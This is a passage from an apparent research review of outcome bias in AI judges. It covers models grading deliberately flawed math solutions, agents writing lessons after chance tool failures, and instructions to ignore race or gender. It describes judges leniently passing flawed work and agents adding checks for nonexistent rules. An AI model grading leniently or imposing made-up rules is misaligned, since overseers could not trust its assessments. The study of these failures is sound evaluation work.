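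The averages may also hide shifts in opposite directions, since estimates of an unlikely event have more room to rise than estimates of a likely one. If a model raised its estimates by 10 points for surprising outcomes and lowered them by 14 for an equal number of expected ones, its average shift would be −2, and it would look slightly overcorrected. But it would still show clear hindsight bias about surprising failures, when an analyst or a doctor most needs a fair judge. The plan included separating the two kinds of outcome, but the main results combine them.

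Short scenarios may also be unusually easy. A sentence about an unlocked bicycle offers little material for the kind of causal story that contributes to hindsight bias in people, while a long investment memo contains dozens of details that can look like warnings after a loss. Models might find it much harder to ignore the outcome when judging such a memo. Jhang tested only one wording of the instruction. Experiments that told models to ignore other kinds of information, such as facts they learned in training, have used harder material.

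The models in this experiment estimated the chances of events but never graded anyone's reasoning, which is the largest difference between the experiment and a model judge's work. Knowing the outcome can affect grades and estimates by different amounts. The insolvency professionals' ratings of the rescue plan moved much more than their estimates of the risk. A model that passes Jhang's test could still lower the shipping memo's grade after learning of the loss.

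## Grading flawed mathematics that reaches the right answer

Mathematics is useful for studying how models grade reasoning because an experimenter can determine whether each step of a solution follows from the earlier ones. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to grade solutions that had correct final answers but deliberately broken reasoning. The models often gave these solutions full marks. This shows leniency when the answer is right, but it doesn't show whether the same models would be too harsh when the answer is wrong, and mathematics is poorly suited to testing that.

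### Breaking the reasoning and keeping the answer

Sun and colleagues started from school and competition problems that came with correct worked solutions. A sample problem in their grading prompt is typical of the easier ones. In a class of 24 students, half are reading, a third are playing board games, and the rest are doing homework. A sound solution finds that 12 are reading and 8 are playing, adds these to get 20, and subtracts 20 from 24 to get 4. There were four ways of damaging a solution like this:

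- **Missing premise:** the question omits a fact, such as the size of the class, but the solution still uses it.
- **Shuffled steps:** the solution subtracts 20 from 24 before working out where the 20 comes from.
- **Missing step:** the solution leaves out something essential, such as how many students are playing board games.
- **Circular reasoning:** the solution asserts the answer in impressive language and never derives it. Gemini 3 Flash wrote these.

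This gave 1,001 flawed solutions with right answers, between 228 and 259 of each kind. Two control sets covered 861 of the original problems. One paired each problem with its sound solution, and the other with a solution by Gemini 3 Flash that contained a mistake and ended in a wrong answer.

The judges graded every solution from 0 to 3, with 3 meaning entirely correct. A grade counted as accurate if it was 3 for a sound solution or anything lower for a flawed one. This standard is generous, because a judge that gave a circular argument 2 out of 3 still counted as having caught the flaw.

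The prompt instructed the judges to grade strictly on the validity of the reasoning. Its rubric listed logical leaps and invented premises as faults, and its six graded examples included a shuffled solution that scored 1 and a solution with invented premises that scored 0.

### How the models and people did

The table gives the share of problems solved correctly and the share of solutions graded accurately. The ranges run from the worst of the nine models to the best.

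| Task | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Solving the problem | At least 94.7% | 80.8% |
| Grading sound reasoning, right answer | 90.5–96.6% | 83.1% |
| Grading flawed reasoning, wrong answer | 97.4–99.9% | 80.3% |
| Grading flawed reasoning, right answer | 25.2–83.4% | 74.5% |

OpenAI's o1, the oldest of the nine models, marked down only 25.2% of the flawed solutions that reached the right answer. GPT-5 marked down 51.6%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 78.9%, and Claude Fable 5, the best of the nine, 83.4%. Newer models generally do better, but even Claude Fable 5 gave full marks to one in six. Too little reasoning probably doesn't explain these errors, because all nine models ran at a high reasoning setting and wrote more when grading these solutions than when solving the problems.

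The models caught most of the circular solutions, but many struggled with shuffled steps, and all did poorly when a step was missing. The trouble with shuffled steps is surprising, because the prompt described that flaw and included a graded example of it, but had no graded example of a circular solution.

Some of these errors are disagreements about what matters in a solution. GPT-5.4 noticed that one solution's steps were out of order, called this "not ideal", and gave the solution a 3 because every calculation was correct. Many teachers would do the same, although the prompt's instructions called for a lower grade. How much working a student must write down is also debatable, and people performed close to chance on solutions with a missing step.

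The judges' high detection rates on wrong-answer solutions don't prove that the answer made the difference, because the two sets contain different flaws. A wrong-answer solution might have an arithmetic slip, which is easier to spot than a missing step. To check whether the judges were just recognising Gemini's writing style, Sun and colleagues generated 240 wrong solutions in the style of the originals. Five models still caught between 88.75% and 99.58% of them. This test controls for style but not for the kind of mistake.

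The human figures come from 195 adults in the United States. Each solved three problems and graded nine solutions using the same rubric and examples, with a small bonus for each correct item. They were only 6.3 percentage points less accurate at grading flawed solutions with right answers than at solving problems.

People were more accurate than most of the models on these solutions, but the comparison favors people. They graded only grade-school problems, while the models also graded harder competition problems, on which they did worse. People also marked down 17% of the sound solutions, compared with less than 10% for every model, and a harsher grader will catch more flaws. When accuracy on sound solutions and accuracy on flawed ones with right answers are averaged, people score 79%, GPT-5 at most 74% and Claude Fable 5 at least 87%. The firmer finding is that people's accuracy on flawed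 solutions was only 6 points lower when the answer was right, while every model's was at least 14 points lower.

### Twenty trucks

In one problem, Jeff has 60 toy vehicles, with twice as many cars as trucks, and the task is to find the number of trucks. The circular solution cites a made-up "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" and describes the number of trucks as "axiomatically mandated to be 20". It then justifies 20 as the number that completes the set of 60 when doubled to give the number of cars.

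GPT-6 Astra gave this 3 out of 3. It turned the remark about doubling into an equation, t + 2t = 60, solved it to get t = 20, and confirmed that 20 trucks and 40 cars make 60 vehicles. It called the invented principles unnecessary but took off no marks, on the grounds that the student had also given "sufficient, correct mathematical reasoning".

The student never wrote that equation. The judge supplied the missing derivation and gave the student credit for it. The solution does correctly check that 20 and twice 20 add up to 60, but it doesn't explain how to find 20.

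Judges fill gaps like this in ordinary student work too. In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) had models grade 224 real high-school exam answers. One student found the right area for a triangle but skipped the algebra for its sides, and an expert gave 9 out of 14. Gemini 3 Pro gave 14, writing that the student's mention of the law of cosines "implies this step was performed". On another answer, Gemini 3 Pro identified a major algebra error and still gave 11 out of 14, while the expert gave 2. Mao and colleagues picked these cases because the disagreements were large, so the cases don't show how common this leniency is.

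*LogicGraph* (2026) describes a similar failure in formal logic. A solution drew a conclusion without citing the rule it needed. A formal checking program rejected the step, but the model judges passed it.

Some evidence comes from outside mathematics. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, had ten models write answers with deliberately bad explanations and then judge their own work. Agreement between the models' judgements and what they had set out to write was 0.79 when the answer was also wrong, but only 0.58 when it was right, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some of this difference may arise because it is hard to write a truly bad explanation for a right answer.

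### Why a right answer earns leniency

Sun and colleagues attribute much of the problem to what they call answer confirmation bias. The judge can work out the correct answer, finds that the solution matches it, and then grades the steps leniently.

Some of the evidence comes from the judges' written reasoning, or from summaries of it where companies withhold the full reasoning. Another model, Claude Haiku 5.5, classified each text. On many of the flawed solutions with right answers, the judge solved the problem first and then compared answers. Judges also missed flaws, or noticed them and excused them. DeepSeek R1 noted that a student had never used a distance given in the question, but concluded that the student must have used it "internally". Such excuses largely disappeared when the answer was wrong.

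The classification is rough, since it matched human labels on only about three-quarters of 100 samples. A judge can also make the error without solving the problem first. For example, Claude Haiku 5.5 classified GPT-6 Astra's reasoning about the trucks as checking the student's steps directly.

Sun and colleagues also trained probes on four open models to tell sound solutions from flawed ones. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations. In gpt-oss-20b, the probe was about 89% accurate on solutions that the model had graded correctly, but less than 50% accurate on flawed solutions that the model had wrongly accepted. Because this probe was trained only on correctly graded solutions, it may have learned to predict the model's verdict. They therefore trained another probe with the wrongly accepted solutions included, but its accuracy on them was still close to chance.

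The model rejected only 22.8% of solutions with shuffled steps, although a probe identified 84.0% of them as flawed. For solutions with missing premises, the model rejected 68.2% and the probe identified 66.4%. The model therefore seems to detect that steps are out of order but accept the solution anyway, whereas it often fails to detect a missing premise.

To test most directly whether the right answer caused a model to pass flawed solutions, Sun and colleagues took flawed solutions the model had passed and added 1 to the final answer, leaving the reasoning unchanged. In another version, they kept the right answer in the text but replaced the model's internal activations for it with those produced by the wrong answer. They did this either in all of the model's layers, the successive stages of its processing, or in a single layer. The table shows how often the verdict flipped.

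| Model | Wrong answer in the text | Activations replaced in all layers | Activations replaced in one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 69.8% | 55.6% | 14.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 80.5% | 80.5% | 47.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 50.5% | 52.2% | 27.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 87.3% | 85.6% | 44.1% |

The answer clearly affects the verdict. But the swap, which adds 1 to a right answer, also introduces a real mistake that a judge should reject. In one example, gpt-oss-20b passed a circular solution to an algebra problem, then rejected it after the swap because a coefficient was wrong, and still did not object to the circular reasoning. So the swap shows that many of these solutions passed only because their answers were right, but not that the judge would have found the original flaw if it hadn't known whether the answer was right.

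Answer confirmation also requires a judge that can find the answer. When it can't, the reasoning may instead influence whether it accepts the answer. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) tested judges on answers to factual questions, of which 23.2% were correct. Qwen3-8B, a small model, accepted 57.8% of the answers when it saw them alone and 88.0% when it also saw the reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5's acceptance rate fell from 43.0% to 18.8%, so the stronger judge used the reasoning to find errors.

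### Stricter instructions

Sun and colleagues also gave the four open models a shorter prompt that came close to telling them to ignore the final answer. It instructed them to fail any solution with gaps or invalid steps, even if the final answer "happens to match the right answer". The models still passed many flawed solutions. Because this prompt also changed the grading scale, comparing it with the longer prompt can't show what share of the bias remains after the instruction. The tests of internal activations used the shorter prompt.

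Mao and colleagues had no more success with prompts for grading exam answers. With the standard prompt, Gemini 3 Pro missed the expert's score by two or more points on 28.7% of answers. Adding an explicit verification stage raised this share to 34.8%, and having several copies of the model vote raised it to 31.2%.

Checking one step at a time is more promising. In *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025), judging each step in a separate call raised QwQ-32B's score for locating the first error from 74.5 to 79.3 out of 100. Each call showed only the steps so far, so the judge didn't see the student's final answer until the end. This blinding is weak, though, because a judge that can solve the problem can work out the answer itself. No one appears to have tried the method on the flawed solutions used by Sun and colleagues.

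### Models trained to check steps

Sun and colleagues tested three process reward models, which should suit this task better because developers train them to score each step of a solution. They also tested Jev, a model that grades whole solutions. All four models caught a smaller share of flaws when the answer was right (41.6% to 67.8%) than when it was wrong (69.5% to 93.8%). Missing steps were again the hardest to catch, at 18% to 49%.

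The way developers label training data may partly explain this. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) explains that human labels are expensive, so many developers infer whether a step is correct from how solutions turn out. In a common version, a model completes the solution many times from a given step, and the step's score is the share of attempts that reach the right answer. A strong model can repair a flawed step and still reach the right answer, so the flawed step gets a high score. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) gives another possible reason. Even failed solutions contain many correct steps, so training on them biases the checker toward judging steps correct.

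Sun and colleagues suspect, but didn't test, that ordinary reasoning models are lenient for a related reason, which is that training rewards them for reaching right answers. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests that rewarding results doesn't have to make models lenient. It describes a method that rewards a model only for correctly judging whether a solution's final answer is right, and reports that the model also gets better at checking individual steps. Whether a model is rewarded for solving or for judging may matter more than whether the reward depends on a result.

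### Sound reasoning with a wrong answer

Measuring a harshness gap requires sound reasoning that leads to a bad outcome. Sun and colleagues had no sound solutions with wrong answers, and could not have made any, because valid steps from true premises always lead to a true answer. A solution with a wrong answer must contain a mistake, so a judge is right to mark it down. The shipping memo, by contrast, could be faultless even though the firm lost its money.

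A wrong answer is also much stronger evidence about the reasoning than a right one. Suppose that 80% of solutions are sound, and that one in ten flawed solutions reaches the right answer. A right answer should then raise the chance that the reasoning is sound from 80% to about 98%, while a wrong answer should lower it to zero. Checking the answer therefore works very well as a shortcut on ordinary solutions. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, found that right answers and sound reasoning almost always went together when models solved problems from a standard mathematics test. The shortcut fails on the solutions that Sun and colleagues wrote because all of them reach the right answer through flawed reasoning.

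Flawed reasoning reaches the right answer much more often when there are few possible answers. Wang and colleagues also had models pick the better of two responses and explain why. Gemini 2.5 Pro's explanation was flawed in 26% of the cases where it picked correctly, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's in 34%. An investment memo that recommends either buying or not buying also has only two possible answers, so a careless analyst will often be right by luck. Leniency toward flawed reasoning after a good result could therefore matter more for such memos than for mathematics.

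An experimenter could imitate the missing case by giving the judge a sound solution and a false answer key. But *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) found that judges tend to rely on their own knowledge when it conflicts with the reference answer. A strong judge might work out that the key was wrong, and a judge that accepted the key would be right to infer that the solution had a mistake.

In mathematics, the closest example of harshness is an excessive penalty for a real error. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) describes an automatic grader that sometimes penalised a single flaw twice, which could reduce a largely sound proof to 0 out of 7. One proof that it marked too low contained a correct analysis of several cases but ended in a wrong expression. The double counting may explain the low grade without any effect from the wrong ending.

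A judge that only gives a bonus for success, like the invented judge of the shipping memo, could produce all the results that Sun and colleagues found and still have a harshness gap of zero. Testing for harshness requires tasks in which a well-reasoned choice can fail by chance, such as gambles, forecasts or decisions whose outcomes an experimenter assigns at random.

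## Lessons that models write after a chance failure

For *Lessons from Luck*, an October 2026 experiment, Kazuki Nakayashiki created tasks in which a sound choice can fail purely by chance. Each model writes a lesson from the choice instead of grading it, and a fresh session of the same model reads that lesson before facing the same choice. After the better option failed by chance, the lessons led some models to pick the worse one. Two changes to the instruction for writing lessons reduced this effect on average, but neither worked for every model.

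### Agents that learn from their own runs

An agent normally starts each task with no memory of earlier ones. *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that gives an agent lessons from its past runs. After each run, a model judge labels the run a success or a failure without seeing a correct answer. A model then writes up to three short lessons from the run, which the agent receives when it faces a similar task. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, this raised the success rate on a web browsing test from 40.5% to 48.8%.

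The instruction for writing a lesson depends on the judge's label. After a success, the model has to explain why the run worked. After a failure, it has to work out why the run failed and suggest ways to prevent another failure. The failure instruction assumes that the agent could have done better, which is false if it made the right choice and was unlucky.

In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026), an agent's accuracy was 76.6% when it kept plain records of its earlier runs and 43.2% when a model repeatedly rewrote those records as lessons. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) found that agents' results on multi-step tasks are noisy, and that learning from those results can amplify the noise. Neither finding shows how much of the problem comes from luck.

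### Two tools and a scripted run

In a sample task from *Lessons from Luck*, an agent exports sales records every night. It can use either of two tools, Ellery or Zanric, which do the same job at the same cost. According to the log, Ellery succeeded in 202 of its last 240 runs (84%) and Zanric in 145 of 240 (60%). Nakayashiki put 256 invented tasks like this through three stages:

1. **The previous run.** A script had the agent choose either the better or the worse tool, which then either succeeded or returned a temporary error. Every task appeared in all four combinations, so the result carried no information about the quality of the choice.
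2. **The lesson.** A model read the run and wrote a lesson, following ReasoningBank's instruction for that result with small changes.
3. **The next choice.** A fresh session of the same model received the log, a line reporting the previous result, and one memory item. It then named the tool it would call first in a new run.

The memory item was the lesson from that run, the lesson from the same run with the opposite result, an irrelevant note, or just an instruction to use the worse tool. The session always included the tools' success rates, so the lesson from that run could add advice but no new evidence about the tools.

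Nakayashiki deposited a fixed analysis plan before collecting the main data. Eleven models gave 90,084 usable answers. Scoring depended only on which tool the model named, so it needed no model judge.

### What the lesson added

The main measure covers the runs in which the agent had used the better tool. It compares how often the next session chose the worse tool:

luck effect = (lesson after failure − irrelevant note after failure) − (lesson after success − irrelevant note after success)

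After a failure, sessions chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time with the lesson and 0.4% with the irrelevant note. After a success, the rate was 0.1% with either. The luck effect is (11.6 − 0.4) − (0.1 − 0.1), or 11.2 percentage points (95% interval 9.7 to 12.6). Subtracting the difference after a success removes any general tendency of lessons to cause odd choices, though there was almost none.

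Neither the failure nor the lesson had much effect by itself. When sessions included a report of the failure and only an irrelevant note in memory, models chose the worse tool 11 times in 2,816, and all 11 answers came from Qwen 3.8 Max. When sessions included the failure lesson and a report that the previous run had succeeded, models chose the worse tool 0.2% of the time.

The choice changed only when a session included both the lesson and the reported failure. But no session included a note that repeated the failure without giving advice, so part of the effect could come from repeating the failure.

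People can change their strategy after a failure even without writing down a lesson. Marcatto, Cosulich and Ferrante (2015), in *Once bitten, twice shy*, had 105 students play a rigged round of blackjack. Ninety of them sensibly stopped at 18, and all 90 lost. Some then saw that another card would have won, while others saw that it would have lost too. When they reached 18 again in the next round, 44% of the first group took another card, compared with 24% of the second.

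Marcatto and colleagues also describe a 2005 experiment by Ratner and Herbst that is closer to the two-tool design. People chose between two brokers, one with a better success rate. Those who learned that the better broker had failed were less willing to choose her again, even though she still had the better record. They may have drawn their own lesson from the failure, since they weren't given one.

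### Differences among the models

The effect varied widely between models. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose the worse tool after the better one had failed, whichever lesson they read. With the failure lesson, Qwen 3.8 Max chose it 39.1% of the time and DeepSeek V4 Pro 27.7%. Mistral Large 4, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Kimi K3 and Grok 4.7 also showed an effect that passed the planned tests.

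Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna fall in between, at 5.1% and 3.1%. Neither result passed the strictest planned test, though Claude Haiku 5.5 failed it because of a single answer, which named one tool but gave a reason for choosing the other. These results do not show that either model is immune.

A model that ignores a bad directive can still follow a bad lesson that it wrote itself. Kimi K3 never used the worse tool in 1,024 answers when given a bare directive to do so, and Grok 4.7 used it four times. When they read lessons they had written after a failure, they chose the worse tool in 12.5% and 10.5% of cases, respectively. A developer who checked an agent's memory only by planting bad directives would have missed this problem in both models.

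Because each model read only its own lessons, the differences could come from how the models wrote the lessons or how they read them. Swapping lessons between Qwen 3.8 Max and Claude Opus 5.5 would help separate the two.

### When the log rules out a continuing fault

Half of the logs included a statement that failures were independent, meaning that one failure does not make the next more likely. The luck effect was 4.2 points in those tasks and 18.1 points in tasks whose logs did not specify whether failures were independent, so most of the average effect comes from the second group.

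Only the 4.2 points are clearly an error. Given the statement that failures are independent, last night's error has no bearing on tonight's run, and Ellery's 84% still beats Zanric's 60%. Without that statement, the error could be a sign that Ellery is still down. Suppose that Ellery either works as usual or is completely broken, and that Zanric is unaffected. Switching then makes sense if Ellery has more than about a 28% chance of still being broken, because its overall chance of success would fall below 60%. A 28% chance is high after one temporary error in a long and stable record, but it isn't absurd.

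The larger effect still needs explaining, because the model hardly ever switched in sessions that had the same logs but an irrelevant note. The lesson somehow made a continuing fault seem more likely, or made switching seem like the standard response. The prompt described memory items only as saved from earlier runs, so the model might also have treated the lesson as based on more than a single failure.

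Nakayashiki doesn't treat this split as a test of the statement, because the two halves contain different tasks. The gap is large enough that the statement probably helped, and it is only one sentence long. A developer should add it only if it is true, since an agent wrongly told that failures are independent will keep calling a broken tool.

### Good advice in the wrong place

One of Qwen 3.8 Max's lessons shows how reasonable advice can lead to a bad choice. A backup tool with an 85% success rate had failed, and the alternative succeeded 54% of the time. Qwen advised trying the other tool in the same run if the first one fails, which is better than giving up. But the next session applied the advice to a new run and started with the weaker tool, even though failures were independent according to the log.

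After a software build failed, Grok 4.7 advised future sessions not to choose tools by long-run averages alone and called the historical success rate "a weak tie-break, not a health check". The two tools had succeeded in 86% and 66% of their past runs. Those rates were the best evidence available, but the next session chose the tool with the 66% rate.

After a shipping request failed, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote that a tool with an 88% success rate should fail about once in eight runs, and it advised staying with the original choice. The next session used the same tool.

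Nakayashiki selected these examples by fixed rules but did not count how often lessons took each form. Naming the worse tool in a lesson doesn't seem to be what misleads the reader. Claude Opus 5.5 named it in 67% of its failure lessons and never chose it afterwards, while Grok 4.7 named it in none of its lessons and still chose it in 10.5% of cases.

The version of the instruction may also matter. Nakayashiki used the text from ReasoningBank's released code, which calls for "concrete, actionable recovery procedures" after a failure. The version printed in the original paper calls for general insights instead. A model told to write recovery procedures will naturally write about switching tools, so the printed version might have produced a smaller effect.

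### Two changes to the writing instruction

One remedy added a three-sentence note about decision quality. The note told the writer to judge whether the choice was sound given what the agent knew beforehand, said that a single result does not prove this either way, and allowed the writer to recommend something different only if the choice had been unsound. The other remedy replaced the separate success and failure instructions with a single neutral version, which invited the writer to say so if nothing needed to change. Neither remedy blinded the writer to how the run had ended.

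The table shows how often sessions chose the worse tool after a chance failure of the better one.

| Model | Irrelevant note | Lesson, original instruction | Lesson, decision-quality note | Lesson, one wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0% | 3.1% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0% | 5.1% | 2.0% | 1.6% |
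| Grok 4.7 | 0% | 10.5% | 2.0% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0% | 12.5% | 0% | 0.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 0% | 12.5% | 10.5% | 0.4% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 0% | 16.9% | 18.4% | 15.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0% | 27.7% | 16.0% | 3.1% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 4.3% | 39.1% | 33.1% | 6.6% |
| **Average** | **0.4%** | **11.6%** | **7.5%** | **3.1%** |

With the irrelevant note as the baseline, the remaining share for the decision-quality note is (7.5 − 0.4) / (11.6 − 0.4), or about 0.63. For the single wording, it is (3.1 − 0.4) / (11.6 − 0.4), or about 0.24.

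Under the plan, a remedy counted as reducing harm only if it lowered both the luck effect and the simple difference between the lesson and the irrelevant note after a failure. The 95% interval for each reduction also had to exclude zero. Both remedies met this criterion on average across all eleven models. Among the six models with a clear effect, the decision-quality note met it in Gemini 3.8 Flash, Grok 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and the single wording met it in all but Mistral Large 4.

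A remedy that missed the criterion may still have had some effect. In Qwen 3.8 Max, the decision-quality note reduced the lesson's effect after a failure by 5.5 points, but the interval runs from a reduction of 13.4 to an increase of 2.4. With 256 tasks, the experiment could not distinguish a modest benefit from none. The same is true of Kimi K3, where the note reduced the effect by 2.0 points.

Mistral Large 4 is more convincing evidence that the remedies can fail, because neither changed its rate by more than two points. In one case, the instruction included the decision-quality note, but the model's lesson still advised switching tools immediately after a database error, "even if the first tool has higher historical reliability". In the next session, the model followed this advice and started with a tool that had worked 59% of the time instead of one that had worked 83% of the time. The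 note might sometimes fail because it restricts which decisions the writer may criticise, while a lesson can recommend a recovery step without criticising the decision. Nakayashiki did not test this explanation.

The single wording did better on average, but not in every model. Grok 4.7's rate was 6.3% with the single wording and 2.0% with the decision-quality note. The single wording also combines two changes, neutral phrasing and the option to change nothing, so either or both could explain its better average.

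Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Guardrails*, isolated the effect of an instruction's wording in a different task. Models read records of a simple board game and chose which checks to add to the software around a player. Every move was legal, so the right answer was to add none. In some games a square came up more than once by coincidence. When the instruction described the games as failing, models added a check enforcing a nonexistent rule in 15 of 60 runs. With a neutral instruction, they did so in none of 60. The result was also none of 60 when the researchers kept the original instruction and added one sentence stating that the rules were complete and the legality labels correct.

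Those two changes resemble the single wording and the statement about independence, and here each was enough by itself. However, GLM-5.1 produced 11 of the 15 errors, so the evidence is mostly about one model. The neutral instruction was also not enough when Wang and colleagues ran four rounds in which models could add checks but not remove them. By the last round, the model had added the useless check in 11 of 60 runs. A remedy that works on one lesson may therefore fail in an agent that keeps accumulating lessons.

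Nakayashiki's experiment didn't test either remedy on a failure that the agent should have learned from. All the errors were temporary, and the better tool stayed better throughout. If a tool had really broken, a writer allowed to change nothing might have done so, leaving the agent to repeat the mistake in the next session. An instruction that made agents ignore every failure would score perfectly in this experiment but be harmful in practice.

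### Why lucky successes did no similar damage

When the agent had used the worse tool and succeeded by luck, models chose that tool again in 0.4% of sessions with the resulting lesson and 0.3% with an irrelevant note. The luck effect was 0.2 percentage points (95% interval −0.1 to 0.5). DeepSeek V4 Pro came closest to a problem, choosing the worse tool in 8 of 256 tasks with the lesson and in none with the irrelevant note.

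Nakayashiki suggests that the failure instruction causes the asymmetry by implying a fault and asking for a change. That can't be the whole explanation, because the success instruction is also leading. It implies that the run contains a strategy worth repeating, and a writer could easily have responded by praising Zanric. The log probably stops this from doing harm. A session has no evidence to justify choosing Zanric at 60% over Ellery at 84%, but it can cite last night's error as a reason to abandon Ellery.

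The scripts also differed in whether the agent explained its choice. An agent that chose the better tool cited the tool's reliability, while one that chose the worse tool gave no reason. After a chance failure, the model writing the lesson could criticize the agent's reasoning, as Grok 4.7 did, but after a lucky success it had no reasoning to praise.

Part of the asymmetry may also come from having only two tools. Advice to switch after a failure does harm if the better tool failed, but looks like good judgement if the worse one did. A model could therefore have a general habit of advising a switch after failures, and the experiment would record an error only when the better tool failed.

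This result seems to conflict with the mathematics experiments, in which models often gave full marks to flawed reasoning that reached the right answer. But the flaw in choosing Zanric is easier to notice than a missing step in a proof, because it is visible in two numbers. A lucky success may do more damage when the record makes a bad choice less obvious.

### From a lesson to a grade

A lesson is only indirect evidence of how a model would grade the original choice. Qwen 3.8 Max's advice about backups did not criticise the choice of the more reliable tool, and Qwen might have given that choice full marks if asked. The harm came when the next session used the advice in the wrong situation. In such a case, luck does have an effect, but not through outcome bias in how the model that wrote the lesson assessed the choice.

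The experiment could also miss a bias, because the models only choose one tool or the other and the gap between the tools is wide. If a failure lowered a model's estimate of Ellery from 84% to 70%, the model would still choose Ellery over Zanric and appear unbiased. The three models that never chose the worse tool might still lower a grade by a point or two after a failure.

The same tasks could measure a harshness gap directly if each model rated the agent's choice before writing anything and if some runs left out the ending, which would add the missing foresight condition.

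## Telling a model to ignore what it knows, or keeping it from the model

A judge told to ignore the result has to work out what it would have said without it. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, tested whether two models could ignore a person's race and gender, or which side of a dispute the user was on. None of the experiments involved an outcome, so they can't show how strongly results affect a judge, but the models likewise had to work out what they would have said without a piece of information.

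### The same model without the information

People are bad at ignoring what they know, even when accuracy earns them money. With a model, researchers can delete the information and ask again in a new conversation. Christian and Mazor used these blinded answers as a baseline to measure the error in each case, which is impossible with people.

The study turned 65 yes/no decisions from a 2023 dataset by Tamkin and colleagues into templates, so that versions of the same decision differed only in race, gender and the matching grammar. In each decision, such as whether to approve a loan or award a scholarship, "yes" favoured the person concerned. Two genders and four races gave 520 prompts. Another 65 prompts left out race and gender and referred to the person as "they". The models were GPT-4.1 and a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Neither is recent, and both had to answer in one word without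 reasoning first.

The measure was how strongly the model leaned towards "yes", in logits (the natural logarithm of the odds). Zero logits means a 50% chance of "yes", 3 means about 95%, and −3 means about 5%. The table shows the average distance between the answers and the blinded ones, regardless of direction.

| Prompt | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 3.85 | 1.34 |
| "Do not discriminate" | 4.85 | 2.48 |
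| Ignore race and gender | 4.64 | 2.49 |
| What would you have decided if you didn't know them? | 9.24 | 5.46 |
| Consider only a redacted version, with the original still in the conversation | 7.25 | 3.81 |

Without an instruction, GPT-4.1's average distance was 3.85 logits, enough to turn a 50% chance of "yes" into 98%. Every instruction made the distance larger. Telling GPT-4.1 to ignore what it knew increased the distance by about a fifth. The distance more than doubled when GPT-4.1 was asked what it would have decided without that knowledge.

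A large change in logits can leave the decision the same. A rise from 95% to 99.9995% is about 9 logits, and the answer is "yes" at both ends. Some of the changes here did matter, because asking the model what it would have decided pushed it towards "yes" particularly where its blinded answer was "no".

In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, four newer configurations averaged only 1.9 to 4.0 percentage points below foresight after a similar instruction. Because these are averages, errors in opposite directions cancel, which doesn't happen in Christian and Mazor's distances.

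### Less group bias, but worse answers

The same instructions partly reduced the bias between groups. This is compatible with the table, because the gap between groups can shrink even as the answers move further from the blinded answer. For example, suppose a model's blinded answer is 0 logits, and its answers are +1 for a man and −1 for a woman. The gap between them is 2, and their average distance from the blinded answer is 1. If an instruction moves both answers to +5, the gap disappears, but the average distance grows to 5.

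A model judge could fail in the same way. Suppose it gives the shipping memo 7.0 when it sees no result, but 9.0 after either a loss or a gain when told to ignore the result. Comparing only the scores after good and bad results would show no bias. An experiment would need a foresight condition, in which the judge sees no result, to show that both scores are two points too high.

Some of the extra distance may come from the wording of the instructions. Christian and Mazor compared all the instructions with the same 65 blinded prompts, which contained none of them. A sentence about discrimination might make a model more generous to everyone, including people whose race and gender it doesn't know.

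In the scholarship case, GPT-4.1 originally favoured men by 0.67 logits. When asked what it would have decided without knowing the applicant's race and gender, it overcorrected and favoured women by 1.95 logits. The question was the same for men and women, so wording alone can't explain reversals like this one, and the model must still have been using gender.

The last row of the table tests blinding a judge halfway through a conversation. Christian and Mazor showed the model the full case, followed by a clean version presented as the model's own rewrite, and asked it to imagine that it had never seen the original. Race and gender no longer had a statistically significant effect, but GPT-4.1's answers were still 7.25 logits away from the answers it gave when blinded. Pasting a clean copy of a memo below one that reveals the loss is therefore a poor substitute for starting a new conversation.

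### Asking a fresh copy

Christian and Mazor then gave the models a tool for consulting a fresh copy of themselves. The model writes a prompt, the copy answers it without seeing anything else, and the model reads the reply before giving its own answer. If the prompt leaves out race and gender, the copy answers without knowing them.

The models often didn't use the tool. When told to ignore the information, GPT-4.1 called the tool in 24% of cases and Qwen in 30%. When asked what they would have decided without knowing, GPT-4.1 called it in 35% of cases and Qwen in 8%. When told not to discriminate, they almost never called it.

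GPT-4.1 never stated the person's race or gender in these calls, but it used gendered pronouns in 33% of them with the ignore instruction and 18% with the "if you didn't know" question. Overall, it sent a prompt free of gendered pronouns in only about 16% and 29% of all cases, respectively. Qwen used gendered pronouns in most of its calls. Some calls also omitted the question, as if the copy could see the earlier conversation.

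Christian and Mazor wrote the redacted prompts themselves to test whether the models would accept a blinded answer. Both models mostly adopted the copy's answer. Their answers were then closer to the blinded ones than they had been with no instruction, and no significant race or gender bias remained.

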